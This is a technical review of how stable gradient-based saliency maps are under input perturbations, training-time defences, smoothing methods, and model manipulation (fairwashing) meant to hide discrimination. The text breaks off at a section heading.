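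The second penalty weights the change in each pixel's score. If the change goes against the sign of the original score, the penalty is the size of the change. If it reinforces the original score, the penalty is the size of the change multiplied by the size of the original score. For a pixel with a score of 0.5, the penalty is 0.1 for a fall of 0.1 and 0.05 for a rise of 0.1. For a pixel with a score of 0.02, the penalty for a rise of 0.1 is only 0.002.

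This weighting only lightly penalizes large increases in the importance of low-scored pixels, even though the paper lists large changes in these pixels among the causes of unstable maps. An attacker could exploit this by raising the importance of enough of them to displace the original top pixels.

The paper also treats the IG scores between x and x′ as equal to the difference between the two maps computed from the black baseline. They are equal for a linear function, but in the kink example one has a total size of 0.008 and the other 4.0.

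Nevertheless, the networks performed better than those of Chen and colleagues under the same type of attack:

| Dataset | Top-k overlap, IG-SUM-NORM | Top-k overlap, enhanced regularisers |
|---|---|---|
| Flower | 66.3% | 69.5% |
| MNIST | 72.5% | 81.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 72.1% | 81.5% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 74.0% | 77.2% |

Accuracy was equal or slightly higher on all four datasets, and training took at most 20% to 25% longer. The comparison is less certain because Chen and colleagues describe their overlap figures as averages, while *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* reports the same figures as medians.

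On Flower, either penalty alone gave an overlap of about 68%, so combining them added little more than a percentage point. Switching to a wide residual network with different training settings had a far larger effect. The overlap was then 38% after normal training, 81% after adversarial training and 96% with the enhanced regularisers. The larger network with adversarial training thus gave more stable maps than the smaller one with the enhanced regularisers. A 2019 method by Singh and colleagues, which trains the map to resemble the image, reached 80% with the larger network.

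Mehrpanah and colleagues found that the learning rate also affects the stability of the gradient, so a comparison between training methods is convincing only if the other settings are the same.

### Penalising curvature

If unstable maps result from curvature, training can target the curvature itself. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* tests three ways of doing this. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Softplus activations replace ReLU throughout training, so unlike in β-smoothing, the prediction and the explanation come from the same network. The third method adds the squared Frobenius norm of the Hessian to the loss:

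ℓ + ζ · ‖H‖²

Here H is the Hessian of the predicted class's score, and ζ sets the strength of the penalty.

Computing the whole Hessian requires one backward pass for each input value, or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. A random vector v avoids this. If its entries are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, then

average of ‖Hv‖² = ‖H‖²

For a Hessian with 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, ‖Hv‖² is 4v₁² + v₂². Since v₁² and v₂² each average 1, ‖Hv‖² averages 5, the sum of the squared entries of H. To get Hv without computing H, one calculates the number v · ∇f(x) and differentiates it with respect to the input. This takes two backward passes, whatever the size of the image.

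A single random vector gave a relative error of only about 6%. If all the curvature lay in one direction, the error would typically be about 50%. One would expect an error of 6% if the network curved equally in roughly a hundred directions, which fits the earlier evidence that image classifiers curve in many directions.

The following table shows the effect of adding the three methods one after another when training the six-layer CIFAR-10 network. The last column is the Pearson correlation between the gradient maps before and after adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range:

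| Training | Accuracy | Correlation of maps |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no penalty | 85.8% | 0.32 |
| With weight decay | 88.6% | 0.45 |
| With weight decay and softplus, β = 10 | 88.8% | 0.49 |
| With weight decay, softplus and Hessian penalty, ζ = 10⁻⁶ | 88.2% | 0.73 |

The Hessian penalty contributed most of the improvement. The final network was also more accurate than the original one, because moderate weight decay improves accuracy. It was only 0.6 percentage points less accurate than the best network in the table. Other explanations also improved, with the correlation rising from 0.44 to 0.76 for gradient times input and from 0.53 to 0.82 for IG.

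Stronger settings eventually reduce accuracy. With β = 10 and no weight decay, raising ζ from 0 to 10⁻⁴ increased the correlation from 0.34 to 0.90 and lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 84.1%. With ζ = 10⁻², the correlation was 0.94, but accuracy fell to 80.1%. Very strong weight decay without the other methods did worse than ζ = 10⁻⁴ on both measures, with a correlation of 0.64 and an accuracy of 81.4%.

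At ζ = 10⁻², the estimated Hessian norm fell from 504 to 0.43, but the average weight norm fell only from 30 to 17. With a weight norm of 17, the Hessian bound for deep networks is still about 10¹⁴, which is too large to give a useful guarantee.

### Noise is not an attack

*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* calls its noisy images adversarially perturbed, but its main test adds random Gaussian noise, which is not optimised to change the explanation. Additional tests with Laplace noise gave similar results. Softplus and the Hessian penalty helped less under salt-and-pepper noise, which turns a few random pixels black or white.

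Gaussian noise is an especially favourable test for the Hessian penalty. For small noise δ with standard deviation s, the average squared change in the gradient is approximately

average of ‖Hδ‖² = s² · ‖H‖²

This is the penalised quantity multiplied by a constant, so training minimises what the test measures, but on training images instead of test images.

An attacker would choose the direction of greatest curvature. If the curvature is spread equally over 100 of the 3,072 directions, a step in one of them changes the gradient 5.5 times as much as typical noise of the same length. Reducing the Frobenius norm ‖H‖ also lowers this worst case, because H cannot stretch a step in any direction by more than a factor of ‖H‖. But we cannot infer the correlation under an attack from a correlation of 0.73 under noise.

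Wang and colleagues penalise curvature only in the direction where it is greatest, which better matches the direction an attacker would choose. Their method, Smooth Surface Regularization, adds the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian to the training loss. That eigenvalue is the greatest factor by which this Hessian can stretch a step.

The method also works with ReLU, because the loss is curved even where the class scores are linear. If p_c is the probability of class c, g_c the gradient of its score, and ḡ the average of these gradients weighted by the probabilities, then within a linear piece

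H = Σ p_c · (g_c − ḡ)(g_c − ḡ)ᵀ

With two classes, the largest eigenvalue is p(1 − p) · ‖g₁ − g₂‖². It is small if the two class gradients are similar or if the network is confident. For the same gradients, the penalty at a probability of 99% is about a twenty-fifth of what it is at 50%.

Training with this formula takes less computation than training with the objectives of Chen and colleagues, because it needs no attack step. However, the formula leaves out the kinks, so two networks with the same class scores and gradients at x receive the same penalty even if one of them has a kink right next to x.

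The theorem that motivates the method uses the largest absolute eigenvalue to bound the change in the gradient. This bound is only a first-order approximation, so it does not guarantee a limit on the change for a step of a given size. Wang and colleagues report that the regulariser makes attributions more robust without a significant loss of accuracy, and evaluate their defences with optimised attacks.

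### What adversarial training does to explanations

Adversarial training was designed to make predictions robust, but it also made explanations much more robust to the attacks on Flower. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, find that it makes saliency maps sparser and more stable under input noise, but less stable by another measure. They try to repair this with a small smoothing layer inside the network.

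Their theoretical analysis concerns a one-layer network φ(w·x). If the second derivative of φ never exceeds K in absolute value, a step δ changes the plain gradient by at most

K · ‖w‖² · ‖δ‖

For IG with baseline x⁰, where S is the greatest slope of φ, the limit is

(S · ‖w‖ + ½ · K · ‖w‖² · ‖x − x⁰‖) · ‖δ‖

Both inequalities are correct, and both support keeping weights small and curvature low. But in a one-layer network, the plain gradient's ranking of the features never changes, so the first bound limits only changes in the overall scale of the map. The analysis motivates the experiments but gives no guarantee for the deep networks they use.

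Bhusal and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on Imagenette. For each dataset, they compared normal training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with the smoothing layer. They evaluated the maps on 1,000 test images that all three networks classified correctly.

The cost in accuracy was much higher than in the earlier experiments on Flower:

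| Dataset | Normal | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Imagenette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy under an attack on the prediction from 4.8% to 54.3% on CIFAR-10, but only from 1.6% to 12.2% on Imagenette. The Imagenette network lost a quarter of its accuracy on unattacked images and still did not become very robust, so it is a weak test case for the effects of robust training.

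To test input-side stability, Bhusal and colleagues added Gaussian noise that left the prediction unchanged and measured the SSIM between the maps. Normal training gave the least stable maps on all three datasets. Adversarial training gave more stable ones, and the smoothing layer increased stability further, most clearly on Imagenette. Like the CIFAR-10 experiments of 2020, this test uses random noise instead of an optimised attack.

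Output-side stability relates the change in the map to the change in the network's output. The measure, relative output stability, is the largest value of

(relative change in the map) / (change in the class scores)

among nearby inputs with the same predicted label. A lower value is better. A high value means that the map can change considerably while the class scores hardly move. The results were as follows:

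| Dataset and explanation | Normal | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, plain gradient | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST, IG | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10, plain gradient | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| CIFAR-10, IG | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.36 |
| Imagenette, plain gradient | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| Imagenette, IG | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 |

Adversarial training gave a worse value in all six comparisons, although the difference for IG on Imagenette is tiny. The maps did not necessarily change more, because the value is the change in the map divided by the change in the class scores. Adversarial training is meant to make the scores change less, so it tends to reduce the denominator. Suppose a perturbation changes a map by 10% and the class scores by 0.5, for a ratio of 0.2. If adversarial training reduces these changes to 8% and 0.2, the ratio doubles to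 0.4 even though the map changes less.

Sparsity may also contribute. The measure divides the change in each pixel's score by the original score, so a rise from 0.001 to 0.003 counts ten times as much as a fall from 0.5 to 0.4. Adversarial training produces more scores close to zero. On Fashion-MNIST, it raised the Gini index of the gradient maps from 0.54 to 0.74. The index is 0 if all pixels have equal scores and approaches 1 if only one pixel has a nonzero score.

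The ratio is still relevant to attacks that keep the output nearly constant. But it does not measure top-k overlap under an attack of fixed size, which adversarial training clearly improved.

### A smoothing layer inside the network

The remedy from Bhusal and colleagues acts on a feature map A, the grid of activations inside the network after its first block of layers. It adds a blurred copy of the feature map to the original:

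A + C(blurred A)

where the blur is a Gaussian filter over three by three positions and C is a learned mixture of the channels. The layer stays in the network after training, so it also affects predictions. Since A itself passes through unchanged, the layer does not remove sharp local variations. It can only reduce their share of the total signal.

For the plain gradient on Fashion-MNIST, smoothing reversed about two thirds of the deterioration in output-side stability, but on CIFAR-10 it made almost no difference. The smoothed network still has a worse value than the normally trained one in all six comparisons in the table. However, a second table in the paper gives 4.16 instead of 4.36 for IG on CIFAR-10, which would make the smoothed network better in that case.

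The position of the smoothing layer also mattered. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training without the layer worsened the value for the plain gradient by 0.22 compared with normal training. Placing the layer after the first block reduced this gap to 0.21, but placing it after the second block increased the gap to 0.23, and after the third to 0.24.

These small differences are hard to interpret because the tables contain single values without error bars. Comparing the Gaussian filter with the mean filter gives an idea of the uncertainty, because the two should behave almost alike. According to the formula in the paper's appendix, the Gaussian filter for a 28 by 28 image has a standard deviation of 4.55. Within a three by three window, its corners therefore weigh 95% as much as its centre, while a mean filter weights all nine positions equally.

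Bhusal and colleagues also tested a mean filter. For IG on Fashion-MNIST, it gave a value of 10.18, compared with 8.56 for the Gaussian filter and 9.19 without smoothing. If the published formula matches the implementation, the two filters are nearly identical, yet their results differ by more than the improvement attributed to smoothing. Random variation between training runs could explain much of the effect.

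People preferred the maps from the smoothed networks. In one study, 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated from 1 to 5 whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision. The average was 2.08 for normal training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. Ratings of trust in the classification differed little between the last two, at 3.08 and 3.14. These ratings measure how convincing a map looks, and a manipulated map can look convincing too.

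### What a stronger test would require

A trained defence is built into the network's weights, so an attacker who knows the weights and optimises against the network's own explanation map is already attacking the defended system. The tests on Flower use such an attack, but the tests with Gaussian noise do not.

Even an attack with full access to the weights can miss harmful perturbations, for instance those just across a kink, because training that reduces curvature also weakens the second derivatives that guide the search. A more demanding test would start the search from many random points and use softplus copies of the network with several values of β. It would also try perturbations found on other networks, since finding them does not depend on the defended network's curvature.

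An adaptive attack could also exploit what a particular penalty does not cover. It could get around the enhanced regularisers by raising the scores of many unimportant pixels instead of lowering those of the important ones. If a network was trained for stable IG maps, the attack could target the plain gradient. The main experiments in these papers include no attack designed around the specific penalty.

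Only the interval-based training of Wicker and colleagues penalises a proven upper limit on the change in the gradient, so the same calculation can certify the explanation map of a new image. The attack step of Chen and colleagues finds only one bad perturbation, and a worse one may exist. The two Hessian penalties measure the curvature only at the image itself. Reducing any of these last three quantities to almost zero would prove nothing about a perturbation of a given size.

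## Does a more stable explanation still describe the network?

A map that gives every image the same scores is perfectly stable but gives the user no information about any image. *On the Generalization of Gradient-Based Neural Network Interpretations*, by Choi and Farnia, reports that adding more noise in SmoothGrad reduces the variance of the map but biases it towards a constant explanation of this kind.

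The kink example, 3 · ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + 2 · ReLU(x₂ − x₁), shows how this happens. Its gradient is (3, 1) at the input (2, 1) and (1, 3) at the input (1, 2). These inputs are far apart and the network treats them differently, so their explanations should differ too. Exact SmoothGrad maps, averaged over infinitely many copies, gradually lose the difference:

| Noise σ | Map at (2, 1) | Map at (1, 2) | Distance between the maps |
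|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | (3.00, 1.00) | (1.00, 3.00) | 2.83 |
| 1 | (2.45, 1.32) | (1.00, 2.50) | 1.87 |
| 10 | (0.79, 1.48) | (0.56, 1.64) | 0.28 |
| without limit | (0.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 1.5) | 0 |

With σ = 0.15, smoothing barely changes the map at (2, 1) because the kink is almost five standard deviations away. With σ = 10, the map ranks x₂ first at that point, although the network responds three times as strongly to x₁. With this much noise, each hidden unit is on for about half of the noisy copies wherever the input lies, so the map hardly depends on the input.

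### Is the method or the network at fault?

Ghorbani and colleagues blame the network, because the gradient is correct for both the original and the perturbed image. They therefore suggest changing the network, through training that limits its non-linearity, or changing its inputs, by rounding them to a few discrete levels.

The same paper gives a pathology example that counts against this view, in which a fragile explanation is a problem in use even though the prediction is robust. Users often read a map causally and conclude that a tumour is malignant because of the highlighted section. A doctor planning a biopsy wants to know about the tissue, and a second scan of the same patient would have slightly different pixel values. A map that holds for only one exact set of values doesn't answer the doctor's question, even if it is correct for that set.

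The two positions are compatible because they concern different questions. In the kink example, the gradient (3, 1) correctly describes the network at (1.001, 0.999). But if the inputs come from an instrument with an error of 0.15, the true values could lie on either side of the kink, so the SmoothGrad map for that noise level, (2.008, 1.992), is the better summary. For a developer debugging the network at exactly that input, the same averaging would hide what the network does.

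### Redefining similar inputs

*Rethinking Robustness* (December 2025) argues that robustness tests often count a network's weaknesses against the explanation method. A network, especially a poorly trained one, may respond very differently to two images that look alike to a person. In one of its examples, random noise of up to 0.05 per value caused the network to misclassify about half of the noisy images, and noise of up to 0.06 raised the share to 85%. A change in the explanation of such an image may simply reflect a change in the network's decision.

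The paper therefore requires similar inputs to have similar outputs as well. If F_y is the score before softmax of the class y predicted for x, an input x′ is similar to x if

|F_y(x) − F_y(x′)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ρ

The proposed measure, Output Similarity-based Robustness (OSR), is the average change in the explanation over similar inputs:

OSR(x) = average of ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

Lower values are better. Because OSR is an average, it does not measure the worst case that an attacker looks for.

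The output condition is also weaker than it seems. It restricts only the predicted class's score, whereas Dombrowski and colleagues kept the whole output vector nearly constant. The images shown in the paper use δ = 5, which is large enough to lower a confidence of 99.9% to 87% if the predicted class's score falls by 5 and the other scores stay the same.

The paper samples similar inputs with a generative adversarial network (GAN). Its generator turns random numbers into images, and a second part learns to tell them from real ones. The "real" images are about 1,500 copies of the single image under study, which keeps the generated images close to it without an explicit limit ρ. Every image needs its own GAN, which takes about 46 seconds to train for a CIFAR-10 image and three minutes for a chest X-ray.

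An additional training term is supposed to keep the class score within δ of the original. With d = F_y(x) − F_y(x′), the published formula sets the penalty to |d − δ| if d is below δ and to zero otherwise. For δ = 5, an image with an unchanged score gets a penalty of 5, while one whose score has fallen by 8 gets none. The formula therefore favours images that the definition excludes. It may be a misprint, since the paper reports that the generated images stay within δ.

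The experiments compare explanation methods on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays. Each dataset has a well-trained network and one trained for only one or two passes through the data. On CIFAR-10 their accuracies are 83.9% and 56.9%. OSR ranked the explanation methods in the same order for both networks. An older measure, which compares an image's map with those of nearby training images, ranked them differently for each network. It placed IG last for the well-trained CIFAR-10 network but fourth for the poorly trained one. The paper concludes that OSR evaluates the explanation method independently of the network.

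A consistent order of methods across networks is weak evidence for this, because a method that returned the same map for every input would come first on every network. OSR also compares the raw maps, so dividing all of a method's scores by ten makes it look ten times as robust without changing the ranking of any feature. Some of the consistency could therefore come from differences in scale between the methods.

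Nor can the order be the same for all networks. Consider a single input that moves from 0.999 to 1.001, with a baseline of 0 for IG:

| Function | Change in output | Change in plain gradient | Change in IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.002 | 0 | 0.002 |
| ReLU(x − 1) | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 |

The plain gradient is more stable for the first function, and IG is more stable for the second. Both pairs of inputs count as similar for any reasonable δ, as do the two inputs on either side of the kink in the earlier example, which have identical outputs but opposite rankings. The new definition can exclude inputs on which the network changes its decision, but the network's curvature still affects the result.

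*Rethinking Robustness* also tested fidelity by replacing random sets of features with baseline values and measuring the correlation between the drop in the class score and the sum of those features' attribution scores. IG and gradient times input had low robustness but higher fidelity. SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity.

The test favours explanations that account for a feature's distance from the baseline, as IG and gradient times input do. For a linear network with a black baseline, gradient times input predicts the drop exactly, but the plain gradient does not, even though it describes the network perfectly. This advantage can't explain why SmoothGrad also did worse than the plain gradient, so SmoothGrad's averaging probably reduced its fidelity in these experiments.

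### What Gaussian smoothing costs

*Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* analyses this trade-off mathematically, but its theorems concern stability to changes in the training data, not the input. The stability error measures how much replacing one training image can change the distance between a network's map and the average map over all possible training sets. A low stability error does not imply robustness to attacks on the input, so the theorems do not account for the protection that SmoothGrad gave against such attacks.

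The paper proves an upper bound on the stability error of the plain gradient. For SmoothGrad, the bound is the same except for an additional factor,

(A/σ)^r

where A depends on the weight norms and the number of layers. The exponent r lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the learning rate and on the curvature of the training loss. The introduction describes the improvement as a factor of 1/σ, but this overstates it. With r = ½, doubling the noise lowers the bound by 29% instead of 50%.

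The paper also describes the factor as smaller than 1, which is not always true. For five layers with operator norms of 4 and σ = 0.15, A/σ is 0.013, so smoothing greatly reduces the bound. For two layers with norms of 1, A/σ is 6.7, and the bound is higher for SmoothGrad than for the plain gradient.

The other side of the trade-off is the fidelity error, the distance between the smoothed map and the plain gradient. For an input with m features, it is at most

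Λ · σ · √m

where Λ again depends on the weight norms. The proof requires a smooth activation, so it excludes ReLU. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and σ = 0.15, σ√m is 58. A two-layer network with norms of 1 has Λ = 1, so its fidelity error is at most 58. But the gradients of this network are never longer than 1, so no two maps can differ by more than 2, and the bound is vacuous.

The theorems thus give two upper bounds that move in opposite directions as σ grows, but they do not prove that the errors themselves do. In a linear network, smoothing causes no fidelity error. In the kink example with σ = 0.15, the fidelity error is 1.40 at (1.001, 0.999), next to the kink, and practically zero at (2, 1).

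In experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, however, more noise did consistently lower the stability error and raise the fidelity error. The paper also compared the maps of different networks for the same images, with noise of 15% of the pixel range. Overlap in the table is the number of pixels that are among the top 500 in both maps, divided by the number that are among the top 500 in either:

| Networks compared | Explanation | SSIM, plain and smoothed | Overlap, plain and smoothed |
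|---|---|---|---|
| Two ResNet-50s, separate training images | Plain gradient | 0.163, 0.227 | 0.061, 0.122 |
| Two ResNet-50s, separate training images | IG | 0.270, 0.326 | 0.085, 0.163 |
| ResNet-50 and the transformer Swin-T | Plain gradient | 0.095, 0.140 | 0.025, 0.068 |
| Swin-T and the convolutional ConvNeXt-T | IG | 0.268, 0.242 | 0.053, 0.121 |

Smoothing increased the overlap by a factor of about two or more, although it lowered the SSIM in the last row. But agreement remains poor. An overlap of 0.122 means that the two ResNet-50s share only about 109 of their top 500 pixels, even though each learned from half a million images of the same kind. Choi and Farnia found similarly weak agreement on Tiny ImageNet, a set of smaller images. The maps of two convolutional networks, each trained on half of the data, had a rank correlation of only 0.12.

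A gradient map therefore tells us more about one network than about the objects in the picture. That suits a developer looking for the cause of a misclassification, and *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* recommends fidelity for this purpose. A scientist who wants to know which part of a retina indicates anaemia needs a result that can be reproduced with another network, and may accept a map that fits each network less closely.

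### Smoother maps from a smoother network

The fidelity error arises because SmoothGrad smooths only the explanation. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) compares this with training a smoother network and explaining it with the plain gradient. It measures a map's complexity by how grainy the map looks. Fourier analysis breaks the map into waves, with low frequencies for broad shapes and high frequencies for differences between neighbouring pixels. The expected frequency is the average of these frequencies, weighted by the strength of each wave.

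For faithfulness, the paper defines an explanation gap. It treats a smoothed explanation as the gradient of a surrogate function g and adds up ‖∇f(x) − ∇g(x)‖² over the data. The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition. Since the surrogate is often unknown, the experiments use a substitute, the change in expected frequency compared with the plain gradient. These are some of the results on Imagenette, in units of 10⁻⁴:

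| Network | Explanation | Expected frequency | Change from plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 |
| ReLU | SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 |
| ReLU | IG | 0.396 | 0.007 |
| Softplus, β = 0.9 | Plain gradient | 0.202 | 0 |
| Softplus, β = 0.9 | SmoothGrad | 0.196 | 0.005 |

The plain gradient of the softplus network was smoother than the SmoothGrad map of the ReLU network, and it had no gap. But when the networks trained for about 200 passes through the data, those with lower β had lower validation accuracy. The main experiments avoided this difference by stopping all Imagenette networks at 60% accuracy, so the networks they compared were far from fully trained.

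The substitute for the gap is crude because it compares only the texture of two maps. The paper presents the measure's insensitivity to shifts and rotations as an advantage, but the measure would also give a change of zero between a map that highlights the dog and one with the same texture that highlights the sky.

Graininess is not the same as instability either. A linear network whose weights vary wildly from pixel to pixel has a very grainy map, yet that map never changes. The paper's main theorem connects the two properties under particular assumptions. It states that sharp transitions in the network's function appear as high frequencies in the gradient map. The proof replaces the network with a kernel model, a weighted sum of similarity functions centred on the training images, which approximates very wide networks. It then makes these simplifications:

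- The model has a single training image, and its similarity function is e^(−‖x − x′‖), the Laplace kernel.
- Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, as they are in photographs.
- Somewhere in the picture, the brightness of the explained image crosses that of the training image, and the difference between them is approximately linear around that point.

According to a separate lemma, smoothing ReLU before training reduces the high frequencies of the trained function. The proof uses the kernel of a one-hidden-layer network. It treats β as the variance of the Gaussian that smooths ReLU, although the lemma defines β as the inverse of that variance. This error reverses the effect of β, but the proof supports the lemma if β is replaced with 1/β.

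For deep networks, the theory therefore provides predictions to test, not guarantees. The predictions held for the convolutional networks, where expected frequency rose with β on all four datasets, but not for the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The theory predicts a higher expected frequency with ReLU than with the smooth activation GELU, but ViT-B/16 had 0.239 with ReLU and 0.248 with GELU. The paper suggests that transformers may correspond to a different kernel.

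### Do gradients highlight the features that matter?

Both analyses of smoothing measure faithfulness by closeness to the plain gradient, which is only reasonable if the plain gradient shows what the user wants to know. At (2, 3), the earlier function 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁) + ReLU(x₂) has zero gradient with respect to x₁, although setting x₁ to zero would lower the output by 1. An explanation that gave x₁ some credit would count as less faithful than the plain gradient by this standard.

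Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested the plain gradient in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* They made two versions of each image dataset, one with only the pixels scored highest by the gradient in each image and one with only the pixels scored lowest, and trained new classifiers on both. If the gradient finds the informative pixels, the classifiers trained on the highest-scored pixels should be more accurate. On four image benchmarks, the gradients of normally trained networks could fail this test badly, while those of adversarially trained networks passed.

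Retraining can only show that pixels contain information about the label, not that the original network used it. Shah and colleagues therefore also built a dataset in which they knew where the information was. Each image has two blocks, a handwritten digit and an uninformative pattern, in random order. The gradients of normally trained networks highlighted both blocks, whereas those of adversarially trained networks concentrated on the digit. When the digit was always in the top block, normally trained networks' gradients highlighted only that block. This suggests that the gradient for one image also highlights features that are informative in other images.

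Suppose, for example, that an input has ten features. One of them, at a random position, is 1 or −1, and the other nine are 0. The label is the sign of the nonzero feature. The linear network x₁ + … + x₁₀ always predicts the correct label, and its gradient is 1 for every feature. This gradient is correct, because the network would respond to a nonzero feature in any position. It is also perfectly stable, but it does not show which feature decided the label of a particular input.

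The linear network has fragile predictions, however. Lowering every feature by 0.11 changes the output for a positive example from 1 to −0.1. A one-hidden-layer network that ignores small values is much more robust:

f(x) = Σ [ReLU(xᵢ − 0.4) − ReLU(−xᵢ − 0.4)]

The robust network keeps the correct label even if every feature changes by 0.4. Its gradient is 1 for the informative feature and 0 for the other nine, and it stays the same for all perturbations below 0.4. To predict robustly, the network must ignore weak signals in uninformative positions, which removes those positions from the gradient. Gradient times input would also identify the informative feature in the linear network, but only because the other features are zero. It would still give high scores to an uninformative pattern of bright pixels.

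Shah and colleagues prove that, on a simplified version of their two-block dataset, the gradient of a normally trained one-hidden-layer network does not single out the informative part of each input. The evidence for deeper networks and real photographs is experimental. Adversarial training worsened output-side stability in experiments by Bhusal and colleagues, so it is not better in every respect.

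### Changing the description or the thing described

A defence can make the map more stable by describing a different function or by changing the network itself:

| Defence | What the map describes | What makes the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| β-smoothing | A softplus copy of the network | The original network |
| SmoothGrad | The network averaged over noise | The original network |
| MoreauGrad | The Moreau envelope of the network | The original network |
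| Sparsified SmoothGrad | How often each feature ranks near the top among noisy copies | The original network |
| Softplus, curvature penalties or adversarial examples in training | The newly trained network | The newly trained network |

Hessian bounds and interval certificates change neither the map nor the network, unless the network needs special training before the intervals are narrow enough.

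With the first three defences, the function being explained differs from the one used for prediction. A developer can remove this difference by using the smoothed function for prediction as well. If the network's class scores are averaged over noisy copies of the input, the exact SmoothGrad map is the plain gradient of the function used for prediction. This makes prediction slower, and probably less accurate because ordinary networks often misclassify noisy images.

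Even without this step, a user can check whether the two functions predict the same class. SmoothGrad computes the class scores of every noisy copy before the gradients, so averaging those scores takes almost no extra computation. If the averaged scores favour a different class from the network's original prediction, the map describes a function with a different prediction, and the user should not read it as the reason for the network's decision.

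## Do the defences hold when the attacker can change the model?

A bank that rejects a loan application may have to explain the decision. If its network discriminates, the bank could alter the weights until the explanation looks harmless. Guarantees for a fixed network don't prevent this, because a manipulated network's explanations can be perfectly stable and still misleading for every input.

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, illustrate this with a simulated credit model. It is a one-layer network with two features, gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and income, scaled to at most 1. Its class score is 0.9 times gender plus 0.1 times income, so the gradient reveals the discrimination. The bank then adds a third feature, taxes paid, which in the simulation are always 40% of income. The quantity 0.4 · income − taxes is therefore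 zero for every applicant, and adding 1,000 times this quantity to the score changes no decision. But it does change the gradient:

| Model | Gender | Income | Taxes | Gender's share of the total size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 90% |
| Manipulated | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1,000 | 0.06% |

The manipulated score is linear, so a certificate would cover input changes of any size, and SmoothGrad would return the same misleading scores.

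An auditor could still find the discrimination without a map, by submitting pairs of applicants who differ only in gender. For an income of 0.5, both models give a man a 72% chance of approval and a woman 30%. Gradient times input also contains a clue, since its scores for income and taxes, 200.05 and −200, almost cancel. Someone who looks only at the size of each score would miss that the scores cancel.

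### Agreement on the data leaves slopes free

Suppose two inputs are always equal, so that x₁ = x₂ in all real data. The functions x₁ and x₂ are then equally good predictors, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1). More generally, the function

x₁ + λ · (x₁ − x₂)

makes the same predictions for any λ, and its gradient is (1 + λ, −λ). All real inputs lie on a diagonal line. They fix the slope along the line, so the two derivatives must add up to 1, but they leave the slope across the line free. No amount of real test data can tell these functions apart.

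Researchers widely believe that natural images fill only a thin, curved surface in the space of all possible pixel values. Let this surface have d dimensions and the input have D features. Anders and colleagues prove that any smooth function on the surface can be extended smoothly to the whole space, with freely chosen slopes in the D − d perpendicular directions.

The proof starts by bending the coordinates around each point so that the surface becomes flat. Some coordinates, u, then run along the surface, and the others, v, are zero on it. In this neighbourhood the extension is

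f(u) + Σ cᵢ(u) · vᵢ

The sum is zero on the surface, so the function keeps its value there, but its slope in the perpendicular direction i is cᵢ. Smooth weights that add up to 1 then blend the functions from each neighbourhood into a single function. These functions all have the same value on the surface, so blending them adds no slope there.

A second theorem applies this to explanations by showing that, for any target map, there is a classifier with the same outputs on the data surface and a gradient close to the target. Anders and colleagues show that the mean squared error is at most d/D if all entries are between −0.5 and 0.5. For a 30-dimensional data surface and images of 784 pixels, the bound is about 0.04.

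The proof establishes this bound only for coordinates aligned with the surface, and in pixel coordinates it can be wrong. Suppose all D inputs are always equal, and the original gradient is 0.5 for every input while the target is −0.5. Any function that agrees with the original on the data has derivatives that average 0.5, so their mean squared error from the target is at least 1, which exceeds the bound of 1/D.

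The main conclusion still holds, because a supplier can reproduce the part of a target that is perpendicular to the surface and make it much larger than the rest of the gradient. If the target has no special relation to the surface, this part typically has √(1 − d/D) of the target's length, where d is the dimension of the surface and D is the dimension of the input space. For d = 30 and D = 784, that is 98%.

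### What the theorem assumes

The argument requires the following:

- All data lie exactly on a smooth, closed surface.
- The surface has far fewer dimensions than the input space.
- The classifier is smooth, and its derivatives are bounded.

The theorem applies to networks of any depth because it concerns functions, not layers. One layer was enough for the credit model. However, the theorem does not guarantee that a given architecture can represent the manipulated function. The proofs cover the plain gradient, gradient times input and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation. IG and SmoothGrad mostly evaluate the network at points off the surface, where the data do not constrain even its output, so a supplier has at least as much freedom to manipulate these explanations.

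Real data rarely satisfy the first condition exactly. In the credit model, an error of 0.001 in the taxes shifts the manipulated score by 1, which is more than the weight of gender. If the bank adds only 10 times the zero quantity, the same error shifts the score by 0.01, but gender's share of the map rises to 6%. Adding a larger multiple hides gender better but makes the predictions more sensitive to small departures from the surface.

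Testing whether predictions are robust can therefore expose extreme manipulations. If each of the two equal inputs can move by ε, the score x₁ + λ · (x₁ − x₂) changes by up to (|1 + λ| + |λ|) · ε. This is 19ε when the gradient is (10, −9), but only ε when it is (1, 0) or (0, 1). The test therefore rules out the first gradient but cannot distinguish the other two.

### Manipulated image classifiers

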